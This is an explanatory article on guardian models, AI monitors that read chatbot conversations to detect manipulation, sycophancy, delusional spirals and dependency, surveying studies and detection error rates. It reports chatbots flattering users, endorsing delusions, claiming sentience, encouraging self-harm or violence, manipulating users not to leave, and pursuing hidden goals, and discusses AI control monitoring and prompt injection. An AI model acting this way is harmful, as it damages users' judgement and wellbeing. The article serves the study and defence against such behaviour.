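# Guardian models: separate AI monitors that protect a user's reasoning in chatbot conversations

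## What is a guardian model, and where did the idea come from?

A guardian model is an AI system that reads a person's conversation with a chatbot to protect that person's reasoning. It is separate from the chatbot (the assistant), though the company that runs the assistant (the provider) may also run the guardian. It looks for problems such as manipulation, sycophancy (flattery or agreement that the facts do not warrant), and delusional spirals (long exchanges in which user and assistant reinforce a false belief until it harms the user). It also looks for dependency (reliance on the assistant that displaces the user's own judgement, relationships or obligations). Most of the work on guardian models dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it consists of prototypes.

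In an invented example, a man tells an assistant that he wants to put his $40,000 savings into the lease on a café, and mentions that the last two cafés at that address closed within a year. The assistant replies that he has a rare instinct for business, that doubt is what keeps other people in jobs they hate, and that he should sign this week before someone else does. The reply ignores the two closures, offers unsupported praise, and sets a deadline the man never mentioned. A guardian reading the exchange would flag the reply, which means only that it judges the reply to be a problem. It could then show the man a private note (an advisory), which would leave him free to sign but point out that the assistant hasn't addressed the closures and that the rush to sign came from the assistant.

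### Manipulation and rational persuasion

That note is about how the reply influences him, and it would apply whether or not the café would have failed. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of persuasion, which it defines broadly as AI output that is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the user's autonomy or the quality of the decision. Both definitions concern the text and its likely effect, so a monitor can apply them without determining whether a chatbot intends anything.

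Good arguments can lead to bad results when someone lacks a key fact. A person may accept sound reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's decision-making, from outcome harm, the harm that results from the decision. Advice to track calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. A monitor that judged outcomes would need facts that are often missing from the conversation, but at least part of the process is visible there.

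In practice, the line is hard to draw. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for the benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. Flattery is also hard to classify. In El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking, deception and tactics such as gaslighting carry the highest risk of process harm, and personalisation carries the lowest. Praise falls in between because it builds trust, which makes people more receptive to both good and bad arguments. A guardian that flagged every compliment would therefore also flag the praise a good teacher gives.

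### Ordinary guard models

Much of the technology for such a monitor predates the idea of using it to protect users' reasoning. Companies already place guard models around their chatbots to catch prohibited content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential one from Meta, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained as a classifier, which assigns a text to a category.

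Each request to Llama Guard has four parts:

- numbered categories of violation, with a plain description of what each allows and forbids;
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's;
- the conversation, which may run to many turns (a turn is one message from either side);
- the form the answer must take.

The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, so the probability of that first word also serves as a score. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

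The other five categories are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. The café reply falls into none of the six. Suicide and self-harm, the category closest to a guardian's concerns, had the fewest examples in the annotated data, with 89 of 13,997 user messages and 96 of 13,997 responses.

Later guard models can do more. Granite Guardian also checks for social bias, profanity and answers that the retrieved documents do not support, according to the overview in *Bielik Guard* (2026). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a middle label, "controversial", and a version that checks a reply while the assistant is still generating it. These changes improve content moderation, but they do not by themselves protect a user's judgement. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen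 and colleagues (2025) tried Llama Guard 4 as the monitor in SHIELD, their supervisory system for companion chatbots. It detected none of the replies that a clinician had marked as inappropriate, while general-purpose models in the same role caught many of them.

A different written policy might help. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two freely downloadable guard models that apply whatever policy a developer supplies. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator chooses the categories, definitions and thresholds. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists NemotronGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's model as supporting user-defined risks, but not Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 2 to 4 (Inan and colleagues had reported success with new policies in the original Llama Guard). An operator could paste the definition of manipulation above into a flexible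 model today, but it is unclear how well the model would detect manipulation.

### From a score to a flag

A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold, and someone has to choose the threshold. Suppose a guardian reads 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain real manipulation. The base rate is then 1%. If the guardian flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves 95% of the 9,900 harmless conversations alone, its specificity is 95%, and the other 5% are 495 false alarms. It has raised 585 flags, of which 90 are correct. The share of flags that are correct, the positive predictive value, is about 15%. In general:

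positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 10% of conversations were manipulative, 67% of the same guardian's flags would be correct, and if 50% were, 95% would be correct. A test set in which half the conversations are manipulative will therefore make a guardian look much better than ordinary use would.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more manipulative conversations. If it cut sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 99%, the guardian in the 1% case would raise 60 correct flags and 99 false ones. Its flags would be right 38% of the time, but it would miss 40 manipulative conversations instead of 10.

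Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, give a small worked case. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. In ten of them the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot, a one-sided attachment; in ten the chatbot was merely sycophantic; ten were ordinary. After every message they asked a Claude model five separate times whether the conversation was parasocial. All ten parasocial dialogues were caught at every setting they tried. The false alarms depended entirely on the rule:

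| "Yes" votes needed to block | Harmless dialogues blocked, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| All five | 0 |
| At least three | 6 |
| At least one | 12 |

Claude both wrote and judged these dialogues, so the perfect score under the unanimous rule is probably weak evidence about real conversations. The errors under the majority rule are more informative, because they show how mistakes add up when a guardian checks every message. The judge flagged 14 of the 200 messages (7%) in the sycophantic dialogues, which was enough to block six out of ten dialogues.

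### How the proposals differ

Rath and colleagues' "chaperone" rereads the entire conversation at each step, which takes a lot of computation. A dialogue of 20 messages requires 100 calls to the judging model. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built a browser-based tool that classifies one turn at a time. One turn may be enough to catch an invented deadline, but it is a poor basis for judging dependency. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, points out that a single message carries only partial information about whether someone's engagement is compulsive or exclusive. Detecting some patterns may require months of history, which a guardian with access to one chat does not have.

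Guardian designs also differ in whom they watch. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden" that reads the full exchange and looks for manipulation by the assistant. EmoGuard, the safeguard in *EmoAgent* (2025), watches the user, with one module looking for distress and frustration and another for logical fallacies and distorted thinking. That is more intrusive because it assesses the person. But a guardian that ignores the user's side may catch a problem later. In four of Rath and colleagues' ten parasocial dialogues, the unanimous verdict came on a user's message, once on an opening message that ended "You're the only source I trust now."

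After flagging a problem, a guardian can stay silent and keep a record, advise the user, instruct the assistant, block the reply, or call in a person. The warden can only advise the user. EmoGuard sends guidance to the assistant, and the chaperone stops the conversation or has the reply rephrased. A user can ignore mistaken advice but not a mistaken block.

What a guardian does also limits who can run it. Blocking requires control over the assistant's output, which normally only the provider has, but an outside party can give advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a classifier with openly available weights partly so that it might eventually run on the user's own device. In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen goes further and proposes a model that serves only one user and learns from that user's emails, chat logs and past sessions.

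| Guardian | Reads | Watches | Does | Likely operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD, Ben-Zion and colleagues | One message and reply, as tested | Mainly the assistant | Adds a warning | Provider or outside developer |
| Chaperone, Rath and colleagues | Whole conversation | Both | Blocks or rephrases | Provider |
| EmoGuard, *EmoAgent* | Conversation | User | Instructs the assistant | Provider |
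| Warden, Wachowiak and colleagues | Whole conversation | Assistant | Advises privately | Third party |
| AI Watchdog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues | One turn at a time | Assistant | Alerts the user | Third party, later perhaps the user's device |
| Guardian angel, *Guardian Angels* | The user's accumulated records and incoming messages | Anyone who contacts the user | Screens messages and acts for the user | A company the user pays |

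### From recommender systems to guardian angels

The phrase "guardian AI" appeared in 2022 in a proposal on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. The proposed guardian would protect people from recommender systems, the algorithms that pick the next video or post to hold a user's attention, rather than from chatbots. It would wrap around an existing feed and change what the feed optimised for, so that someone could watch mathematics lectures on YouTube without drifting into popular science, or enjoy twenty minutes on Twitter and then get on with the day. One reader preferred the name "servant". Another expected groups of users to abuse the system by flagging their opponents' posts as clickbait. A third thought it could have a larger use, protecting people from AI systems with superhuman powers of persuasion.

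In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues suggested prompting or training language models to detect manipulation in AI output, though they warned that classifiers given a prompt and a few examples had proved exploitable. The 2025 systems focused on companion chatbots, a narrower and more urgent problem. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite the case of a 14-year-old whose parents alleged that a relationship with an AI companion contributed to his suicide. They argue that existing safeguards act too late because they respond to overt danger such as self-harm, when an unhealthy pattern may have been developing for weeks or months. Their system, SHIELD, was meant to intervene earlier, against over-attachment, boundary violations, abusive roleplay, manipulative attempts to prolong a conversation, and encouragement to withdraw from other people.

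The 2026 prototypes protect decisions more than attachments. AI Watchdog looks for dark patterns, conversational moves that steer users against their own interests, such as favouring a particular brand. The warden guards against an assistant with a hidden goal, such as a broker that earns more from one fund than another. Wachowiak and colleagues started from AI control, a field of safety research in which a second model monitors a possibly misaligned one for dangerous actions such as planting security holes in code. They had the monitor watch the conversation instead and warn the user.

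*Guardian Angels*, a proposal Gwern drafted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, starts with a great-aunt who had stopped answering her phone because of scams and let her daughter screen her calls. It predicts that most people will soon be in her position, facing automated fraud, propaganda backed by networks of synthetic media, and chatbots that put their owners' interests before their users'. To protect people, Gwern proposes a model that imitates one person's values and preferences, keeps training on that person's corrections, and asks when it is unsure. Gwern speculates that such a model would also be harder to hijack. An ordinary assistant may follow instructions hidden in an email because it takes instructions from anyone, whereas a model with a fixed identity would treat the email as something to read rather than obey, much as its user would.

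The guardian angel is a design, with a prototype planned based on Gwern's own writings, and Gwern has founded a company to pursue it. The target cost is more than $1,000 a month, at least at first. It differs most from the other proposals in a principle Gwern calls "mental sovereignty", meaning that the guardian must not steer its user in any way that does not derive from the user. SHIELD checks a conversation for five dangers drawn up by a team with clinical training, whereas a guardian angel would judge it by the user's own values. This guards against a paternalistic provider but offers less to someone whose own beliefs are the problem.

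## What would a guardian have to recognise, and how common is it?

A guardian has to recognise manipulation, a delusional spiral or dependency using only what the user and the assistant write, usually without learning what the user did next. Two studies give the best picture so far of what that text looks like. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the vast majority of them unremarkable.

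### What the problems look like in a transcript

Manipulation appears mainly in the assistant's turns. In one of the 19 logs, a user discussing AI sentience cited articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against it. The assistant dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Other replies misrepresent the facts in subtler ways, such as when an assistant claims to feel emotions or promises to do something it has no means of doing. Sharma and colleagues also found many cases of false precision, in which Claude gave confident, specific answers about things nobody could know.

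Both the user and the assistant contribute to a delusional spiral. For example, a user mentions a coincidence at work and asks whether they are imagining things. The assistant replies that the pattern is real. The user comes back with a social media post and a technical fault, and the assistant treats both as proof. Thirty to fifty exchanges later, the supposed plot includes relatives, colleagues and an intelligence agency. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of conversations that followed this pattern and another in which Claude agreed with users that they were prophets or gods. Nine of the 19 logs in Moore and colleagues' study contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user concluded from an assistant's mistaken physics that they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

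Dependency is easier to miss because each request can be sensible on its own. For example, a user asks for help with a text to someone they are dating. The assistant supplies the wording, the emojis and an instruction to wait three or four hours before sending it. The user sends it and returns for help with the next one. In the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues found, users consulted Claude about medicine, law, parenting and work over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, and asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first. They worried about message limits and dismissed therapy or family as useless. Heavy use alone doesn't establish dependency. About a quarter of the users with moderate or severe signs of dependency had no working human support, but a few had plenty.

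In its summary of the Claude study, Anthropic stresses that people asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and usually accepted them with little resistance. The assistant wasn't pushing a reluctant user in most of these exchanges, so a guardian built only to catch pressure from the assistant would miss much of what Sharma and colleagues found.

### Inside 19 harmful chat logs

Moore and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford, recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey and the Human Line Project, which supports people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally. Allan Brooks, whose own spiral had been widely reported, helped them find participants. The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining 19 users had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots in 4,761 conversations. Where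 the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of behaviours, which they cut from 53 to 28 over several rounds. Each of the 28 codes applies either to user messages or to chatbot messages, and comes with a definition and examples of what does and doesn't fit. One code, for instance, covers chatbot messages that attribute grand significance to the user, and another covers user messages that express loneliness. There were too many messages to label by hand, so a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message together with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least seven, but those about self-harm and violence, and a few others, required at least nine.

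By this count, more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic. Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. They endorsed a delusion in 29.4% and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. These figures are averages of the 19 participants' individual rates, which keeps the two people who account for 48% of all messages from dominating the results.

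The 70% figure depends on a broad definition of sycophancy. The definition includes replies that merely restate what the user has said, which a good listener also does. Chatbots dismissed counterevidence, a much clearer warning sign, in only 2.7% of their messages.

The automatic coder also tended to apply codes too often. To test it, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. For every code, they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random. The model's labels matched the human majority's 77.9% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.566, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.613 on a similar scale, so people found the task hard too. Most of the model's errors were false positives. It flagged 116 messages that the majority rejected, and missed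 8 that the majority thought fitted the code. Among the randomly chosen messages, it applied a code 49 times, while the majority did so 25 times.

Many of the published rates are therefore probably too high, some more than others. When people checked messages the model had flagged, they agreed with 11 of 12 for romantic interest from the chatbot, 8 of 12 for delusional thinking by the user, and only 4 of 13 for grand significance. These checks are rough because each code had only 20 test messages. The researchers recommend using their tool for broad statistics or as a filter before human review, and warn against using it to decide whether a conversation is delusional.

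Two researchers reviewed every message the model flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 suicidal flags and 82 of the 133 violent ones. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the violent cases. A few people wrote most of these messages, so the percentages may not be representative of chatbots in general. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

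The study also bears on dependency. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages at the same relative point. The data can't establish whether affection keeps people talking or people who talk for a long time become affectionate.

Because the sample was chosen from people who came to harm, it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people. It also can't establish that the chatbot caused a delusion, since the researchers had no official diagnoses and often only part of a user's chat history. The biggest gap for a guardian's designer is the lack of a comparison group. Assistants praise ordinary users too, so without ordinary logs coded in the same way, nobody can tell which of the 28 behaviours distinguish a spiral from an enthusiastic brainstorming session.

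### How common the problems are across all users

Only the companies that run the assistants can look at general use, and two of them have published estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts people per week, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations.

| Estimate | What it counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
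| OpenAI, October 2025 | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | Conversations | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe attachment | Conversations | 1 in 1,200 |
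| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe reliance or dependency | Conversations | 1 in 2,500 |

OpenAI counts people and Anthropic counts conversations, so someone who has twenty delusional conversations in a week counts once in OpenAI's figures and twenty times in Anthropic's. A weekly share also understates how many people are affected over a year, unless they are the same people every week. Neither company counted manipulation as a separate category, so its base rate is unknown.

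OpenAI describes its method only in outline. It wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had mental health experts review them, and estimated how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. It accepted some false positives in order to find enough of the real cases, and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the shares together would count them more than once. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, the shares amounted to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new shares. If the old shares still held, about 630,000 people would show signs of psychosis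 or mania every week.

Sharma and colleagues took their conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Three of the scales measure what the study calls disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Dependency and attachment have separate scales because they make such distortion more likely but aren't distortion themselves. Another model summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read anyone's chats.

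On the scale for beliefs, "mild" covers flattery or a small factual error that Claude left uncorrected, and "severe" covers confirming a delusion or inventing information. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe (1 in 245 conversations against 1 in 1,300), so a modest tendency to confuse neighbouring levels could change the severe rate substantially. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

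Most of the users in these conversations may not have been harmed, despite the potential for it. The researchers also looked for direct signs of harm, such as users who had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something rarely go back to tell the chatbot.

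User ratings do not help find the missing cases. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether it rose because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or a different kind of user was leaving ratings.

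Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a review of health records at one large medical centre. The review linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and 61% of those cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Someone in a first episode may have no diagnosis yet, so a guardian that protected only users with a known history would probably miss many of them.

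### Common in the logs, rare overall

Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages in the harmful logs, while OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.01% of all messages. These figures can both be right, because a behaviour can be common in one person's log and still be very rare across a whole service. Suppose that 0.07% of users are in a spiral, that 15.5% of their messages are delusional, and that they write as many messages as the average user. Delusional messages would then make up 0.0007 × 0.155, or about 0.011%, of the total. The close match is partly luck, because psychosis and delusional thinking are different things, and people in a spiral probably write far more than average. The heaviest user in the Stanford study exchanged about 200 messages a day with chatbots for 19 months.

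Rarity makes accurate flagging hard, as the worked example with a 1% base rate showed, and these rates are mostly well below 1%. But they vary greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A guardian that read only personal conversations would work with a much higher base rate and intrude on fewer people.

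### Why one message is not enough

A guardian would need to compare turns, because the same message can mean different things at different points in a conversation. "Am I crazy?" is a reasonable question after one odd day at work, but it means something else after the assistant has confirmed thirty-nine earlier suspicions. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. In most of the groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, with each new belief resting on the last one that Claude had confirmed. To detect this, a guardian would need to check, for example, whether the suspected plot now involves more people than before, or whether contrary evidence still changes the user's mind.

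Novels and sound research also become more elaborate as they develop, so growing elaboration doesn't prove that a user is in a spiral. One participant in the Stanford study started out writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A story and a delusion can read almost identically for a long time. Moore and colleagues repeatedly revised their automatic coder to separate roleplay from sincere statements, and they still report mistakes.

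In most conversations where users delegated personal decisions or moral judgements to Claude, the potential for harm stayed about the same from beginning to end. The sign is repetition, so a guardian would have to count how often the user asks Claude to decide or judge for them, and in how many parts of their life.

The pattern may also extend beyond a single chat. Half of the conversations in the Stanford logs had 14 messages or fewer, but some users had hundreds of conversations. One user kept a ritual message meant to bring back the chatbot's personality and pasted it into new chats. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss what builds up over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to carry safety-relevant facts into later conversations as short notes,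 for a limited time. So far OpenAI uses these notes only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out most delusions and nearly all dependency.

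## Can a model detect manipulation, delusion and dependency?

Language models can detect some manipulation and some delusional talk, but published scores range from almost 0 to above 0.9 out of 1. The tests differ at least as much as the models do. Models score well when most of the conversations are manipulative and they only have to say whether each one is, but badly when they have to name the tactic. There is less evidence on dependency, because most tests include too little of a conversation for dependency to appear.

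### SHIELD, step by step

SHIELD, the supervisory system for companion chatbots, has fuller published error rates than most early guardians. It uses an ordinary language model, Meta's Llama Scout 4 17B, with no special training. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions it receives before anything else) describing five concerns: over-attachment, boundary violations, abusive roleplay, manipulative engagement and social isolation. Over-attachment, for example, covers a chatbot that claims real feelings or presents itself as irreplaceable.

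The model then reads one user message and the chatbot's reply. It returns either a fixed phrase that means "no intervention" or the text of a warning, which the user sees together with the reply.

The researchers had several language models write 100 prompts, 18 for each dimension and 10 plain technical questions as controls. Some of each 18 raised an emotional subject innocently, and others tried to provoke a bad reply. Five chatbots answered every prompt once, except for two requests that failed, leaving 498 exchanges. One of the researchers, who had worked as a psychotherapist, read them all and judged 64 of the replies (12.9%) inappropriate.

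| | SHIELD warned | SHIELD did not warn |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate replies | 38 | 26 |
| Appropriate replies | 22 | 411 |

SHIELD therefore had a sensitivity of 59.4% (38 of 64) and a specificity of 94.9% (411 of 433, because one more request failed). Of its 60 warnings, 38 were correct, a positive predictive value of 63.3%. This value would be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer than one in eight replies are likely to be inappropriate.

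Ben-Zion and colleagues also report that SHIELD cut the rate of concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. The 5.2% is the 26 missed replies divided by 498, so it measures the same thing as the sensitivity. The calculation counts a reply as removed once it carries a warning, although the user can still read the reply, and nobody tested whether users would heed the warning.

The researchers tried three versions of the prompt. The counts below follow from the percentages they published.

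| What the prompt contained | Inappropriate replies caught, of 64 | False alarms, of 433 | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of each dimension | 38 | 22 | 63% |
| A few keywords for each | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| Only the names | 19 | 11 | 63% |

Giving SHIELD full definitions instead of names alone doubled both its correct detections and its false alarms. Its warnings became no more reliable, so the effect was much like lowering the threshold for a warning. An operator could choose the prompt to suit the setting, using the long one for a clinic and a shorter one for casual chat.

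With Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor instead, sensitivity fell to 45.3%, while specificity barely changed. Errors also varied with the chatbot being monitored. More than half of the 22 false alarms concerned replies from Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, and none concerned replies from Claude Sonnet 4. SHIELD caught 11 of Gemma's 14 inappropriate replies but only 8 of GPT-4.1's 16. An operator would probably have to measure a guardian's errors again whenever the chatbot changed. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

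Ben-Zion and colleagues did not analyse the 26 replies SHIELD missed or break the results down by dimension, so SHIELD might detect abusive roleplay well and attachment poorly, or the reverse. Because it had only one exchange to read, it could detect a reply that encouraged dependency but could not tell whether a user was already dependent. The researchers present SHIELD as an extension of earlier work that used prompted models to recognise emotional patterns, including OpenAI's April 2025 study of emotional use of ChatGPT.

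### Why Llama Guard caught nothing

Llama Guard 4's categories suggest why it missed all 64 inappropriate replies. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, collected the published definitions of 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of harms that classifiers and benchmarks look for. They sorted the definitions by what each one describes:

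| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's state, or the effect on the user | 15 |
| Too vague to classify | 30 |

All 14 of Llama Guard's categories are kinds of output, such as replies that encourage violent crime, defame a living person or contain erotica. Manipulation, attachment and isolation do not appear in any of them.

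Egal and Taskin studied how chatbots respond when a child lets slip that someone is hurting them. They don't discuss SHIELD, so the claim that the categories caused the failure is an inference. The division between output and user also explains only part of the failure. When a companion chatbot tells a lonely person that it loves them and that their friends don't understand them, those statements are output, and an output classifier could catch them if it had a category for them.

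For dependency, however, the lack of categories about the user matters a great deal. Fourteen of the 15 categories about the user come from benchmarks about children. One of these benchmarks, SproutBench, covers emotional dependency. The only category about the user in a classifier that runs on live conversations is OpenAI's category for self-harm. Developers therefore have a few lists to start from when testing an assistant's effect on users, but almost none for monitoring that effect in real conversations.

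### Classifiers for manipulative dialogue

Research on detecting manipulation began with film dialogue. *MentalManip* (2024) labels dialogues from film scripts for whether they contain manipulation, which of 11 techniques the speaker uses and which of 5 vulnerabilities the speaker exploits. Because manipulation is rare in ordinary dialogue, *MentalManip* searched the scripts for key phrases, then used a classifier trained on 1,378 labelled dialogues to select the dialogues most likely to be manipulative. The 4,000 it kept are therefore those that resemble manipulation on the surface, which are the cases where detectors need the least improvement.

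Even so, models are poor at identifying specific techniques. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports results for four of them: denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalisation. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. Across four ways of prompting the model, the highest F1 for any technique was 0.16, for evasion. The highest for feigned innocence was 0.05. With every prompt, the model missed at least 86% of the cases of each technique. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024) proposed having a model summarise what each speaker wants before it judges the dialogue. This is harder to apply to a chatbot than to film characters, because a chatbot may have no intention behind its flattery.

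In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models write conversations in which a chatbot steers a simulated user towards a particular choice. In most, the chatbot was told to use one of seven tactics, such as guilt-tripping, peer pressure or fear enhancement. In others, it was told only to be persuasive or helpful. In one conversation, an assistant for running meetings hints that a manager who does without the premium version isn't quite succeeding as a leader, and the manager agrees to upgrade.

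Seven people rated the conversations. They found manipulation in about 84% of those written to be manipulative, 75% of those written to be persuasive and 10% of those written to be helpful. The models often became manipulative when they were only told to persuade, which could make it hard for a guardian to separate manipulation from rational persuasion.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.91 at detecting whether a conversation was manipulative at all, with a sensitivity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 87%. But between two thirds and three quarters of the conversations were manipulative, so labeling every conversation manipulative would have achieved an F1 between 0.80 and 0.86. The same figures imply that Gemini flagged roughly 30% to 45% of the conversations that were not manipulative, which would make it unusable in a product where nearly all conversations are harmless.

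Gemini's F1 across all labels, including the individual tactics, was 0.62. It found 91% of the cases of fear enhancement, but fewer than half of its flags for that tactic were correct. It missed more than half of the cases of reciprocity pressure, in which the chatbot does the user a small favour so that the user feels obliged. Showing the models examples made little difference.

Contro and colleagues also trained a much smaller model that could run without sending conversations to a remote server. Its overall F1 was 0.60, almost as good as Gemini's, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a guardian on the user's own device. But on the simple question it scored 0.81, about as well as the rule that flags everything. The researchers conclude that neither model is reliable enough for real oversight, because false alarms would probably far outnumber correct flags.

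### Narrow questions get clearer answers

Part of the trouble is that people disagree about the labels. In ChatbotManip, three people rated each of 100 conversations, and their agreement on whether a conversation was manipulative was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. For individual tactics it was lower. It fell to 0.17 for negging, in which the chatbot makes users feel bad about themselves and implies that doing as it suggests will fix this. A classifier that learns from such labels learns the disagreement as well. (Some of the low values reflect how rarely a tactic appeared, and a measure that allows for this puts agreement on negging at 0.50.)

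Raters can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) covers only how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Two raters checked the replies for six tactics, such as suggesting that the user is leaving too soon or hinting at something the user will miss. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.91 and 1 on all six apps. On five apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, and on the sixth, Flourish, none were.

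A goodbye makes the judgement easier because it shows that the user wants to leave, so anything that gets in the way stands out. Human agreement doesn't prove that a model would do equally well, but it removes one obstacle. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, which followed ChatbotManip, takes a similar approach. Deol, Contro and Brandao generated 630 conversations to train and test classifiers on whether a chatbot recommends a product that the user hasn't asked about. A guardian built from many such narrow detectors would miss any tactic that nobody had listed, but its users could check whether a flag was right.

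### Detecting delusional language

*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect delusion in diaries that people with persecutory thoughts had recorded on their phones. Three openly available models classified 122 transcripts, one from each speaker, by majority vote. Their F1 score was 0.872 for detecting whether a transcript contained delusional content and 0.779 for identifying the type.

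Two licensed clinical psychologists had labelled the same material. Before a third expert settled their differences, they agreed in only 61.8% of cases on whether delusional content was present. They agreed on how intense the speaker's emotions were in only 29% of cases, so the researchers left that question out. The models' score and the psychologists' agreement are different measures, so the high score does not show that the models outperformed the psychologists. It may largely show that the models follow guidelines consistently, since they had the same written guidelines that the third expert used to settle disputes.

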